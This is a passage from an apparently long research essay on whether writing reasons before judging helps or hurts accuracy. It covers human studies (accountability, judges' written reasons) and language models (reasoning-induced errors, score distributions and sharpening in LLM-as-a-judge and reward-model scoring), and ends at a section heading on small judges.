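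Neither group may have changed its mind much. The facts took two minutes to appear, and students who could think for as long as they liked took only another 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion while reading, and that those who then think about it mostly look for ways to support it.

Since this claim failed, there is one less argument against deliberation, but that doesn't show that giving reasons is harmless. These experiments compared people who thought with people who were distracted, and the thinkers didn't have to write anything, so the results neither support nor refute the jam and poster studies.

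### Having to answer to someone

People usually give reasons because someone else wants them. Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large literature on it and asked when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

Whether giving reasons helps depends a lot on what people are held accountable for. Under process accountability, they must explain how they reached a judgment. Under outcome accountability, they must answer for how it turned out. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found in 2011 that process accountability led to more accurate judgments on tasks like the one with the simple bug formula, where people have to weigh several clues. It made no difference on a task with a more complicated formula.

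Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that explaining the process may only look helpful because answering for outcomes makes people's judgments worse. Most studies of this kind compare these two forms of accountability with each other. When the comparison is with people who don't have to justify anything, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiments, the benefit of explaining the process often disappears. Earlier studies also found that it leads people to use more information, including irrelevant information.

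The effect of giving reasons also depends on who will hear them. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with the staff of several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Suppose an account manager knows that her client loves a slogan that tested badly. If she has to justify her recommendation to that client, the easiest argument to make is the one the client already believes.

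Timing probably matters for a similar reason. If she knows before making a recommendation that she will have to explain it, she has a reason to look for weaknesses. If she finds out afterwards, admitting a weakness means admitting a mistake, and it is easier to find arguments for what she has already said. Having to justify a judgment is therefore most likely to improve it if people know about the requirement before they form a view and can't simply tell the audience what it wants to hear.

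### Judges in court

Court judges do a job much like a reward model's, since they compare two sides and often have to explain their verdict. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) ran three studies with serving Chinese judges. In the first, some judges received material designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material influenced judges significantly less when they had to write their reasons before deciding than when they decided at once.

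The writing may not have been necessary. In the second study, Liu found that making judges take time to deliberate reduced the bias in a similar way. In *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020) propose that the response that comes to mind first fades if a person doesn't act on it, which makes other responses more likely. This would explain both results. They cite experiments in which three- and four-year-olds made fewer mistakes after a delay of a few seconds, even when a distraction kept them from using the delay to think.

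On this account, the same pause can help or harm. Suppose a pause makes people switch between two options 30% of the time, whether or not their first answer was right. If 20% of first answers were right, the share of right answers after the pause is

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.38

so accuracy rises by 18 points. If 90% of first answers were right, accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.66. With two options, random switching like this helps only when more than half of the first answers are wrong. An experimenter who chooses a case in which the first reaction is misleading, as Liu did, is therefore likely to find that deliberation helps. One who chooses a case where first reactions are good, like the jam study, is likely to find the opposite. To show that the content of the reasons does any good, a study would need to show that people correct their wrong answers more often than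 they abandon their right ones.

In Liu's third study, judges had someone else write their reasons, as some judges do with law clerks, and this reinforced their biases. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a similar process now used at a court in Shenzhen, where judges make an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judges revise the text. If delegating to a model has the same effect, this process could strengthen a biased first decision.

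A judge's written reasons may not reveal a bias. In experiments reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that Chinese judges influenced by an improper factor could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. A reader of such an opinion would see the legal argument but no sign of the improper factor.

Giving reasons can also change which standard a judge applies. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, studied cases in which formal legal rules conflict with what seems just. A research summary from Bar-Ilan University reports that judges who wrote justifications tended to follow the formal rules more closely and rely less on their own sense of fairness. For example, if a tenant misses a filing deadline by a day because she was in hospital, enforcing the deadline is easier to justify than making an exception.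 Whether writing reasons improves the verdict depends on whether the law should allow an exception in such a case.

### Which tasks reward reasons

Hogarth tries to predict when analysis will be more accurate than intuition, based on how biased people's intuitions about a task are and how hard the task is to analyse correctly. The table shows these predictions.

| Bias in the intuitive answer | Easy to analyse | Moderately hard | Very hard |
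|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Analysis | Analysis | Unclear |
| Medium | Analysis | Little difference | Intuition |
| Small or none | No difference | Intuition | Intuition |

An optical illusion that makes one of two equal lines look longer belongs in the top left corner of the table, because intuition is badly wrong and a ruler can show that the lines are equal. The advertisements belong towards the bottom right. No one has tested the table as a whole, and it has the same weakness as the task-fit hypothesis, since a researcher who already knows the result can easily find a cell that fits it.

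The difficulty of analysis matters so much because analytical errors can be very large. Hogarth imagines a shopper who expects a grocery bill of about $100 and hears the clerk announce $2,376.53. Adding up the prices gives exactly the right total unless someone misplaces a decimal point. Estimating from a glance at the cart never gives the exact total, but it is rarely far off. Suppose the estimate is wrong by $12 on average and a slip in the calculation puts the total off by $900. The calculation then has the larger average error if slips occur in more than one bill in 75. If all that matters is how often the total is exactly right, calculating is much better. The shopper does best by using both, since her rough estimate lets her notice when the calculation has gone wrong.

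Paid annotators who compare chatbot answers make both kinds of judgment. When a polished answer contains a false quotation, the first impression is misleading and the quotation is easy to check, so having to write a reason should help. When two letters of condolence differ only in tone, an annotator may sense which is kinder without being able to say why. If she has to justify her choice, she may choose the longer letter because its length is easy to point to.

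## Do the findings about people carry over to language models?

Some of the findings about people carry over to language models. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested language models with and without written reasoning on six tasks where psychologists had found that verbal thinking makes people perform worse. Reasoning clearly hurt the models' performance on three tasks. On the other three, it helped some models, hurt others or made no clear difference.

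Liu and colleagues propose two conditions for expecting thinking to hurt a model's performance as it does a person's. Thinking has to make people worse at the task, and the limits that cause the harm have to apply to the model too. Someone who forgets half the facts while deliberating may choose badly, but a model that can reread them all doesn't have that problem. If a pattern is hard to put into words, however, a model that reasons in words may do no better than a person.

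### Letters, faces and licence plates

The largest test used artificial grammars. Each grammar is a small network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and any path from start to finish spells a valid string. A model received 15 valid strings and had to classify a new one as valid or invalid under the same grammar. Half of the 4,400 test strings were valid, and the rest had one wrong letter. People can often sort such strings without being able to explain how.

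GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50%, so reasoning first removed more than half of its advantage over guessing. Of the eight models that did the task both ways, seven got significantly worse when they reasoned first, though some by only about two points. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went from 65.9% to 67.7%, which could be due to chance.

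In one transcript, GPT-4o's reasoning led it to a wrong answer. While looking for rules, it wrote that all fifteen example strings had seven letters, though nine were shorter, and it then rejected a valid string for having six. Length is easy to mention, like the chunkiness of a jam, but here it was a poor guide to which strings were valid. Liu and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, which suits how these grammars work, but its accuracy rose only to 68.4%.

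The study's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because it compares two different models. GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly on a subset of 440 strings, while o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%. On a subset of the same size, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned, so most of the drop doesn't depend on switching models.

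In the face task, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person in one of five other pictures. All the faces in a set matched the same description, down to hair type and eye colour. All six models did worse when they reasoned. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. The smallest drop, from 15.8% to 13.8%, was not statistically significant. That model and one other add little evidence because they scored below the 20% expected from guessing. They often answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

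Describing a face is usually thought to harm witnesses' recognition because people recognise a face by how its parts fit together but describe it one feature at a time. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used faces with different descriptions, which should have made words more useful, but reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy even more, from 61% to 32% on 100 sets. Reasoning does seem to harm these models' face matching, but perhaps not for the same reason that describing a face harms witnesses' recognition.

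The third task tested rules with exceptions, as in the mushroom example. A model had to sort ten vehicles into two classes. It went through the list up to 15 times and was told the right answer after each guess. One feature, whether the vehicle suited a warm or a cold climate, predicted the class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could get all ten right by looking up the earlier feedback for each plate.

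| Average passes needed to get all ten right | Direct | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The average of 12.5 passes probably understates GPT-4o's difficulty, because the experiment stopped after 15. With reasoning, the model levelled off at eight correct vehicles out of ten, the number that fit the climate rule. Reasoning had helped on the first pass, when the model had no feedback to look up and could do no better than apply a general rule.

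This problem was easy to fix, unlike the one with the letter strings. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the other features and check whether it had seen the same licence plate before. It then sorted every vehicle correctly on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. The harm had therefore come from writing about the wrong feature, not from writing before answering.

### Where the human weakness did not carry over

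In one of the other tasks, people who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. For example, "If there is a fire, the alarm always rings" contradicts "There is a fire, but the alarm is not ringing", but not "The alarm is not ringing" alone. On one set of such pairs, GPT-4o scored 53.2%, close to chance, when it answered directly and 93.9% when it reasoned first. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best direct score, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% with reasoning. The psychologists deliberately recruited people without training in logic, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about it.

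In another task, the goal is to work out how much water to put in one glass so that it reaches the rim at the same tilt as the water in a second glass. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. The models have no experience of tilting glasses, and reasoning did not significantly change any of the five models' scores. With only 100 questions, though, even a drop of several points might not have been statistically significant.

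The last task, choosing among apartments, most resembles scoring answers, because a judge also has to combine many good and bad features into one verdict. Liu and colleagues wrote statements about 80 features, such as rent or noise, and GPT-4o rated each statement from −5 to 5 for its effect on an average tenant. Each question described four apartments with 80 statements apiece, and the correct choice was the apartment whose statements had the highest average rating. The table shows how often each model chose correctly when it answered directly and when it reasoned first.

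| Lead of the best apartment, per feature | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% → 50% | 57% → 58% | 72% → 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% → 62% | 62% → 72% | 81% → 95% |
| GPT-4o | 47% → 45% | 57% → 56% | 80% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% → 6% | 44% → 5% | 43% → 20% |

Llama's collapse is weak evidence about the quality of its choices, because it often deliberated without giving an answer. The two Claude models improved at every level of difficulty, and GPT-4o improved when the best apartment was clearly better than the others. People in the original experiment saw each statement for four seconds and then had to remember it, while the models could reread all 320 statements. The models' reasoning often amounted to adding up the good and bad points.

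This result is weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than it seems. The human finding came from Dijksterhuis's work on unconscious thought, which did not replicate in a large experiment by Nieuwenstein and colleagues. If thinking doesn't make people worse at choosing apartments, the task fails the first condition, and people don't have a weakness that the models lack.

The task also assumes that adding up is the right method. A sum could still favour a chatbot's answer that has nine good features and one invented quotation. Even so, the result suggests that reasoning can help a model combine many features when they are all in view. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result with gambles. Models that reasoned first nearly always chose the gamble with the highest expected value, while direct answers were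 noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. But when models had to predict what people would choose, they predicted much more rational choices than people actually make. A reward model trained to predict human preferences could make the same mistake.

### How well psychology predicts the failures

Liu and colleagues also tested whether using psychology to choose tasks had turned up cases where reasoning is unusually harmful. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none showed as large an average drop in performance from reasoning. This is weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be, because the results come from only six tasks, and models given the same task tend to fail together.

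The second condition is also easy to apply after the fact, because once a model has done well, a researcher can usually find some ability that it has and people lack. Liu and colleagues did give reasons for expecting the split between the tasks, but they acknowledge that their changes to the human experiments may have removed the harm. For example, a model that had to store the apartments in a limited memory might have done worse after deliberating.

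The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are harder to test in the same way. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that many models write out their working even when asked for only the final answer. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max still gave long answers to 79% of a set of competition mathematics questions, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 2.7 points over its answers in that mode. The gain was 16.0 points over answers that the researchers started for the model and cut off after 16 tokens. In the three tasks where reasoning hurt, Liu and colleagues had limited direct answers to 10 tokens, which left little room for unrequested working. But the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

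Scoring errors can mislead too. After correcting two of them, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reported that, contrary to one of its predictions, direct answers did worse than reasoned ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

### Newer models on other tasks

Several studies of newer models have nevertheless found that thinking helps on some questions and hurts on others. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested models on 100 short puzzles that people find easy, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock that is going to repair your boat. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%. Claude gained 33.3 points and GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 on questions about social intentions. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

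These category results are fragile because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but reports a total of 300 responses per model, which implies only three runs per question. The percentages also fit three runs. If so, a loss of 26.7 points is four answers out of fifteen.

In a larger test, thinking sometimes lowered accuracy on a task where the human research would predict a gain. The task was to identify palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, which can be checked with a simple rule. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model got 95.2% right without thinking and 88.6% with it. With no examples, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. The loss came from rejecting real palindromes, so thinking made the model less likely to answer yes, rather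 like the cautious witnesses in the lineup experiments. Difficulty putting something into words can't easily explain this. Larni and colleagues note that switching on thinking also changes the prompt format and output length, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the loss.

Thinking can also change how a model interprets a sentence. Someone who hears "some students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, although the sentence is strictly true if everyone passed. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how models interpret "some" and "or", changing only the amount of thinking. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking shifted at least one of the two words towards its literal meaning. GPT-5 chose the everyday reading of "some" 20.6 points less often with high effort than with minimal effort. Four open models and DeepSeek-V4 shifted the other way, and the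 direction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the format of the question.

Kou and colleagues then cut off the reasoning at different points and made the model answer. Qwen3-8B gave "some" its everyday reading 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after it finished reasoning. Yet reasoning made the same model 17.5 points more accurate at understanding indirect answers to questions. Neither reading is an error in itself, but the shift resembles the way court judges who wrote justifications followed formal rules more closely.

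*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that when models answered questions about what other people believe or intend, their failures tended to come with longer reasoning. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that harder questions prompting longer reasoning is not the whole explanation. Models often started from the answer options and tried to justify one, and they did better when they had to work out an answer before matching it to the options. A pairwise judge might also start from the answers and try to justify one, since it is given both at the outset.

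*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that thinking had negligible benefits on questions that only require recalling a fact, however hard they were. People estimating the length of the Amazon could combine other things they knew, but a model that has never learned an author's date of birth usually can't work it out.

### Which parts of judging these tasks resemble

These tasks suggest where a rationale might help or harm a judge, but none of them is reward modelling. The predictions in the table are therefore inferences, and only experiments on judging can test them.

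| Part of judging | Most similar tasks | Likely effect of reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a calculation or a logical step | Contradictory statements | Helps |
| Combining a long list of requirements | Apartments | Helps |
| Checking a fact from memory | Knowledge questions | Little change |
| Comparing tone or style | Letter strings, faces | May harm |
| Spotting an exception to a good rule | Vehicles | Harms, unless the prompt points to the exception |
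| Working out what the user meant | "Some" and "or", indirect answers | Could go either way |

The prediction about tone is the least certain. Faces are hard to describe partly because they aren't made of words, but a language model judging a condolence note may be able to quote the exact phrase that makes it cold. The letter strings were also text, though, and reasoning still hurt performance on them. Much depends on whether tact comes from a few phrases that a judge can point to or from a pattern across the whole note.

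Exceptions may be easier to deal with. Suppose a judge has learned that detailed answers are usually better, and a user asks for a one-word reply. If the judge writes a rationale favouring a longer answer for its detail, it would repeat GPT-4o's mistake with the vehicles. Telling the judge to check the user's instructions first might prevent this, as the advice about licence plates prevented GPT-4o's mistake.

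Errors of interpretation are harder to fix with a general instruction. If a user asks for a recipe that uses some of the ingredients in the fridge, and an answer uses all of them, a judge that reasons at length may accept it as literally correct. A judge that reasons less might infer that the user wanted some left over. But if the user had only hinted at this, the judge might need the longer reasoning to interpret the hint correctly.

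Real comparisons mix these parts, so an average can hide opposite effects. For example, a benchmark might have 70 pairs that depend on a calculation and 30 that depend on tone. If reasoning raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 90% on the calculations and lowers it from 80% to 60% on tone, the judge goes from 73 correct verdicts to 81. A developer who wanted the judge to train a model that writes letters of condolence couldn't tell from that eight-point gain that the judge had become worse at assessing tone.

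## How can writing reasons change a score?

Just before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each score it could print. On a ten-point scale, it might give 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. These probabilities make up the score distribution, which contains more information than the printed score.

For a direct judge, the distribution depends only on the input x, meaning the prompt, the answer and the scoring instructions. Its probability for a score s is p(s | x). An explain-first judge could write many different rationales J before the score. Its overall probability for s is therefore a sum over all possible rationales:

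p_explain(s | x) = Σ_J p(J | x) × p(s | x, J)

Suppose a judge gives a score of 7 with probability 0.8 after half of the rationales it might write, and with probability 0.4 after the other half. Its overall probability of giving a 7 is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. In practice, nobody can calculate the full sum because there are too many possible rationales. Normally the judge writes one rationale, and the score comes from p(s | x, J) for that rationale alone.

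### What the writing can add and lose

A rationale contains no new evidence about the answer, since the judge generates it from the same input. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training judges to give numerical scores, makes this assumption explicit by treating the judge's rationale as independent of the true score for a given input. On that assumption, a judge with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from writing a rationale.

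A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing lets it divide a calculation into steps and reuse the results. A judge may not be able to add 2 hours 35 minutes to 9:40 in the single step before its verdict, but it can if it first adds the 2 hours and writes down 11:40. The judge can also number the examples in a response to check that there are exactly five, as the user asked. Stating its criteria before applying them makes it less likely to forget one.

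The same dependence on earlier text can also do harm. A feature the judge mentions appears in both the answer and the rationale, while a feature that is hard to describe appears only in the answer. This could change how much weight the judge gives each feature, much as giving reasons seems to do in people.

Suppose a short, warm letter of condolence deserves an 8 and a long, stiff one deserves a 7. The judge can describe shortness more easily than warmth, so 70% of its rationales focus on the first letter's shortness and give it a 6, while the other 30% describe its warmth and give it a 9. The first letter averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. If the stiff letter gets a 7 every time, it ranks higher on average. Averaging the scores from a hundred rationales would only make this wrong ranking more consistent.

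Writing a rationale can also make a judge concentrate its probability on one score. Before writing, it may give 7 and 8 similar probabilities. After writing that an answer is thorough but has a noticeable error, it may give 7 a probability of 0.98, because an 8 would fit that text badly. This is called sharpening. It is appropriate when the rationale identifies a real error, but it is a problem when the judge could just as easily have written praise and then been equally confident in an 8.

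*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect outside judging. When small models reasoned longer on problems with built-in traps, their confidence could rise without a matching rise in accuracy.

### One rationale or many

Sharpening can make a ranking worse even if the reasoning introduces no bias at all. Suppose a judge scores two answers, and A is in fact slightly better. Reasoning adds no information here, so the judge's distribution over all its rationales is exactly the one it would have given directly:

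| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.1 |

A direct judge that reports the mean ranks A first every time. If the judge instead writes one rationale for each answer, and each rationale leads to a definite 7 or 8, the two answers tie at 7 or at 8 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A wins with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and B wins with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The judge therefore gives the right order only 36% of the time, even though its reasoning was unbiased.

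The direct judge does better because it uses the mean of its score distribution. If it used its most likely score instead, it would give both answers a 7, so they would always tie. The explain-first judge would then do better, since its scores vary randomly but tend to favour A.

Averaging the scores from several independent rationales recovers the ranking gradually.

| Rationales per answer | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
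|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 73.3% | 20.3% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 5.7% | 2.6% |

With four rationales, B wins slightly more often than with one, because there are fewer ties. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rationales, so halving the error takes four times as many rationales. If each rationale is 750 tokens long, writing ten for each of the two answers takes 15,000 tokens, while the direct judge needs two tokens. That many tokens may be acceptable for a benchmark that a developer runs once, but training a policy can require millions of scores.

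Real judges vary about as much as this invented one, which departs from its most common score 40% of the time for A and 10% of the time for B, or 25% on average. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts, with each judge rating each answer ten times. Even the best judges departed from their most common rating about a quarter of the time, and tied scores were widespread.

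Yes-or-no verdicts vary too. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Running the same judge again on the same record, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts. Overall accuracy hardly changed because verdicts flipped in both directions. But a policy in training learns from each verdict, so it would still receive the noise.

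Many developers handle this with a majority vote, but a vote also discards information, because five votes to four and nine votes to none produce the same winner. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that single verdicts from judges with a thinking mode are still noisy, and that common ways of combining verdicts become inconsistent when ties are allowed. They propose a method that uses the full distribution of votes, including how often the judge declares a tie. It needs only the judge's verdicts, which is useful when a company doesn't give outsiders access to its model's probabilities.

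Adding more votes can't remove an error that most of them share, as with the condolence letters. Sun and colleagues found that a vote among the three best judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point. In 99% of cases, at least one of the judges they pooled was right, but the judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, so the majority was often wrong on those. Those votes came from different models, and several rationales from one model probably share even more errors.

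### Testing the score distribution

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether judgments improve when developers use a judge's whole distribution of scores, and how a written rationale affects this. They ran four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without written reasoning. They compared taking the mean of the distribution with taking the mode, or most likely score, which is what a model prints when it always chooses the most likely token.

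The mean score consistently did better than the most likely score. Guessing the most likely score maximizes the chance of being exactly right, but by that standard a near miss is as bad as a large error. If A's true score is 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, guessing 7 gives an average squared error of 0.4 × 1² = 0.40, while guessing the mean, 7.4, gives 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Zhang and colleagues prove that the guess with the smallest average squared error also has the highest possible correlation with the true scores. In practice, the mean also helps rank two answers, because they often share the same most likely score but rarely have the same mean.

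When Wang and colleagues used the mean, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, was right 79.3% of the time when it scored single answers directly and 72.7% when it reasoned first, which is about a third more errors. If reasoning made no difference and the cases were independent, a split of at least 30 to 10 in favour of direct judging would occur about once in 900 tries. Such a split is actually more likely than that, because the 40 cases share the same four judges and two benchmarks, so their results tend to rise and fall together.

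Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to sharpening. In their tests, reasoning tended to narrow the score distribution, sometimes until almost all the probability was on one score. The mean is then nearly the same as the most likely score, so taking the mean no longer helps.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. They had several judges reason first, then correlated both the printed score and the mean of the judge's score distribution with reference scores. For Qwen3-8B, before any training as a judge, the average correlation was 0.436 with the printed score and 0.437 with the mean. For Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained to write feedback and then a score, it was 0.591 with the printed score and 0.607 with the mean. The mean would probably have helped more if the distributions had still been broad after the reasoning. But the gains could be small for other reasons, such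 as a spread that has little to do with the answer's quality.

When small models chose between two answers, however, they often needed the reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% with it to 33.4% without it. One likely reason is that its training rarely included immediate verdicts, so much of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than a loss of insight. Choosing is also harder for a direct judge because it has to assess both answers and compare them before it produces its first token, whereas pointwise scores can be compared afterward by subtraction.

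The study generated only one rationale per judgment, choosing the most likely token at every step. So it measured the score distribution after that one rationale and did not estimate the sum over all possible rationales. In the invented example, one rationale also did badly, but ten nearly restored the right ranking. The study can't show how much of its 6.6-point loss Llama would have recovered with more rationales.

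The four judges are also old, and none was trained in long reasoning as newer models are. A short explanation by an 8-billion-parameter model may contain few useful checks, so the judge can lose the benefit of a broad distribution of scores without gaining much from the explanation. Newer models may gain more from their reasoning, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more accurate with thinking switched on.

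### Keeping the distribution after reasoning

Sharpening does not have to be complete. The judge's uncertainty about a score has two parts, which a standard formula in statistics separates:

total variance = average variance after a rationale + variance between the means of different rationales

Answer A's scores have a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the example where each rationale settled on a single score, all of this variance was between rationales, so only repeated sampling could reveal it. If half of the rationales for A instead left a probability of 0.4 for an 8, some of the variance would be within rationales.

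| Share of A's rationales | Probability of 8 afterwards | Mean afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| One quarter | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| One quarter | 0.2 | 7.2 |

Averaged over all rationales, the probability of an 8 is still 0.4. But most of the variance (0.22 of the 0.24) now remains in the distribution after a single rationale, where a developer can read it. If B's mean varies between 7.05 and 7.15 depending on the rationale, A's mean is higher whichever rationales the judge writes, so one rationale is enough if the developer takes the mean.

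Several newer methods train judges to reason and still give a useful distribution over scores. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained Mistral-7B to write a rationale and then penalised the squared difference between the model's mean score and the reference score. They compared this judge with others that wrote no rationale or that simply printed a score. The table gives each judge's average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets.

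| | Ordinary training, printed score | Training on the mean, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rationale | 0.488 | 0.623 |
| With a rationale | 0.557 | 0.650 |

Reasoning added 0.069 for judges that printed a score but only 0.027 for those that used the mean, so a developer who compared only printed scores would overestimate what reasoning contributed. The direct judge that used its mean also beat the explain-first judge that printed its score.

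The two columns differ in training as well as in how the developers read the score. In a cleaner comparison, Chiang and colleagues kept the training the same, had the judge reason first, and changed only how they read the score. The correlation was 0.521 using the printed score and 0.617 using the mean of the score distribution. Writing a rationale evidently doesn't always make that distribution useless. This judge had learned from its own rationales, paired with reference scores that sometimes disagreed with them, which may have taught it not to be too certain after writing a rationale.

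The source of the rationales mattered a great deal. When Chiang and colleagues trained the judge on the mean but used rationales by GPT-4, the correlation was 0.556, lower than with no rationale. On its training examples, this judge had a typical error of 0.12 points after reading GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 points after its own. It had learned to score from GPT-4's better rationales, which it didn't have when it worked alone. GPT-4 also supplied the reference scores for the training data and for the test set that comes with it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reference scores for the other three test sets are averages of ratings by people or GPT-4. These correlations therefore partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

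Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to favour rationales that lead to good score distributions. Under an ordinary reward for correct scores, two rationales that both end in a correct 5 get the same reward, even if one gives a mean of 4.99 and the other 4.70. Their main reward is the negative squared error of the mean, so the first gets -0.0001 and the second -0.09. The average correlation of a TRACT judge rose from 0.632 to 0.641 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.679 with their method.

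Averaging over several rationales hardly improved these judges. Zhang and colleagues got 0.681 with four rationales and the same with ten. Chiang and colleagues found that extra rationales helped a judge that printed its scores but made little difference to TRACT. Even so, TRACT did better with one rationale than the score-printing judge did with several. We would expect extra rationales to add little in the second version of the example, because little of the variance is left between rationales.

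Another approach is to estimate uncertainty from the model's internal activity. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) fits a linear probe, a simple formula, to that activity to estimate how likely a reasoning judge's verdict is to be right. The estimates are well calibrated and take far less computation than sampling many rationales. A judge's internal activity can therefore contain information about how doubtful a verdict is, even when the judge writes that verdict confidently.

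It is even possible to keep some of the benefit of reasoning without writing anything at the time of scoring. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, trained a model with 27 billion parameters to score generated images on qualities such as realism and how well they match the prompt. This "teacher" reasons first and then gives a score distribution. A "student" with 9 billion parameters learns to give the same distribution at once, by minimising

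loss = Σ_s q_teacher(s) × log(q_teacher(s) / q_student(s))

where q is the probability that each model gives to score s. The student doesn't see the teacher's rationale, so it can't know which one produced a particular distribution. If the teacher wrote many rationales for the same image, the student would minimise its loss by giving the average of the resulting distributions. That average is the sum over rationales that an explain-first judge can't compute directly. In training, the student approximates it by learning from many similar images.

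The teacher agreed with human preferences on 89.6% of image pairs, and the student on 88.6% with a single output token. Another 9-billion-parameter model, which Jin and colleagues trained to reason for itself, wrote about 750 tokens per score and reached only 84.0%. The student learned from a larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's reasoning. The results also come from the company's own image data, and a judge of long written arguments may need more computation than a single step allows.

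Jin and colleagues also found that basing training rewards on the mean score instead of the printed score gave better accuracy with both training methods they tried. Printing turns means of 3.8 and 4.2 into the same 4, so the model gets no reward for distinguishing them.

Most of their training images had only one human score, so the distribution mainly represents the model's uncertainty. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* instead trains judges to match the spread of people's ratings. If 60 of 100 people would rate an answer 7 and the other 40 would rate it 8, the ideal output is a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 8, however much reasoning the judge writes. A rationale that argues convincingly for the 7 would make such a judge less accurate about what people prefer, because it would push the probability of a 7 above 0.6.

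## Does a judge become more accurate when it reasons first?

Reasoning first usually makes an AI judge better at catching mistakes in mathematics and code. On most other comparisons it helps less, and sometimes it has no effect or lowers accuracy. The best evidence comes from models with a thinking mode that researchers can switch off, since the same model can then judge the same pairs with and without reasoning.

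### Small judges on RewardBench

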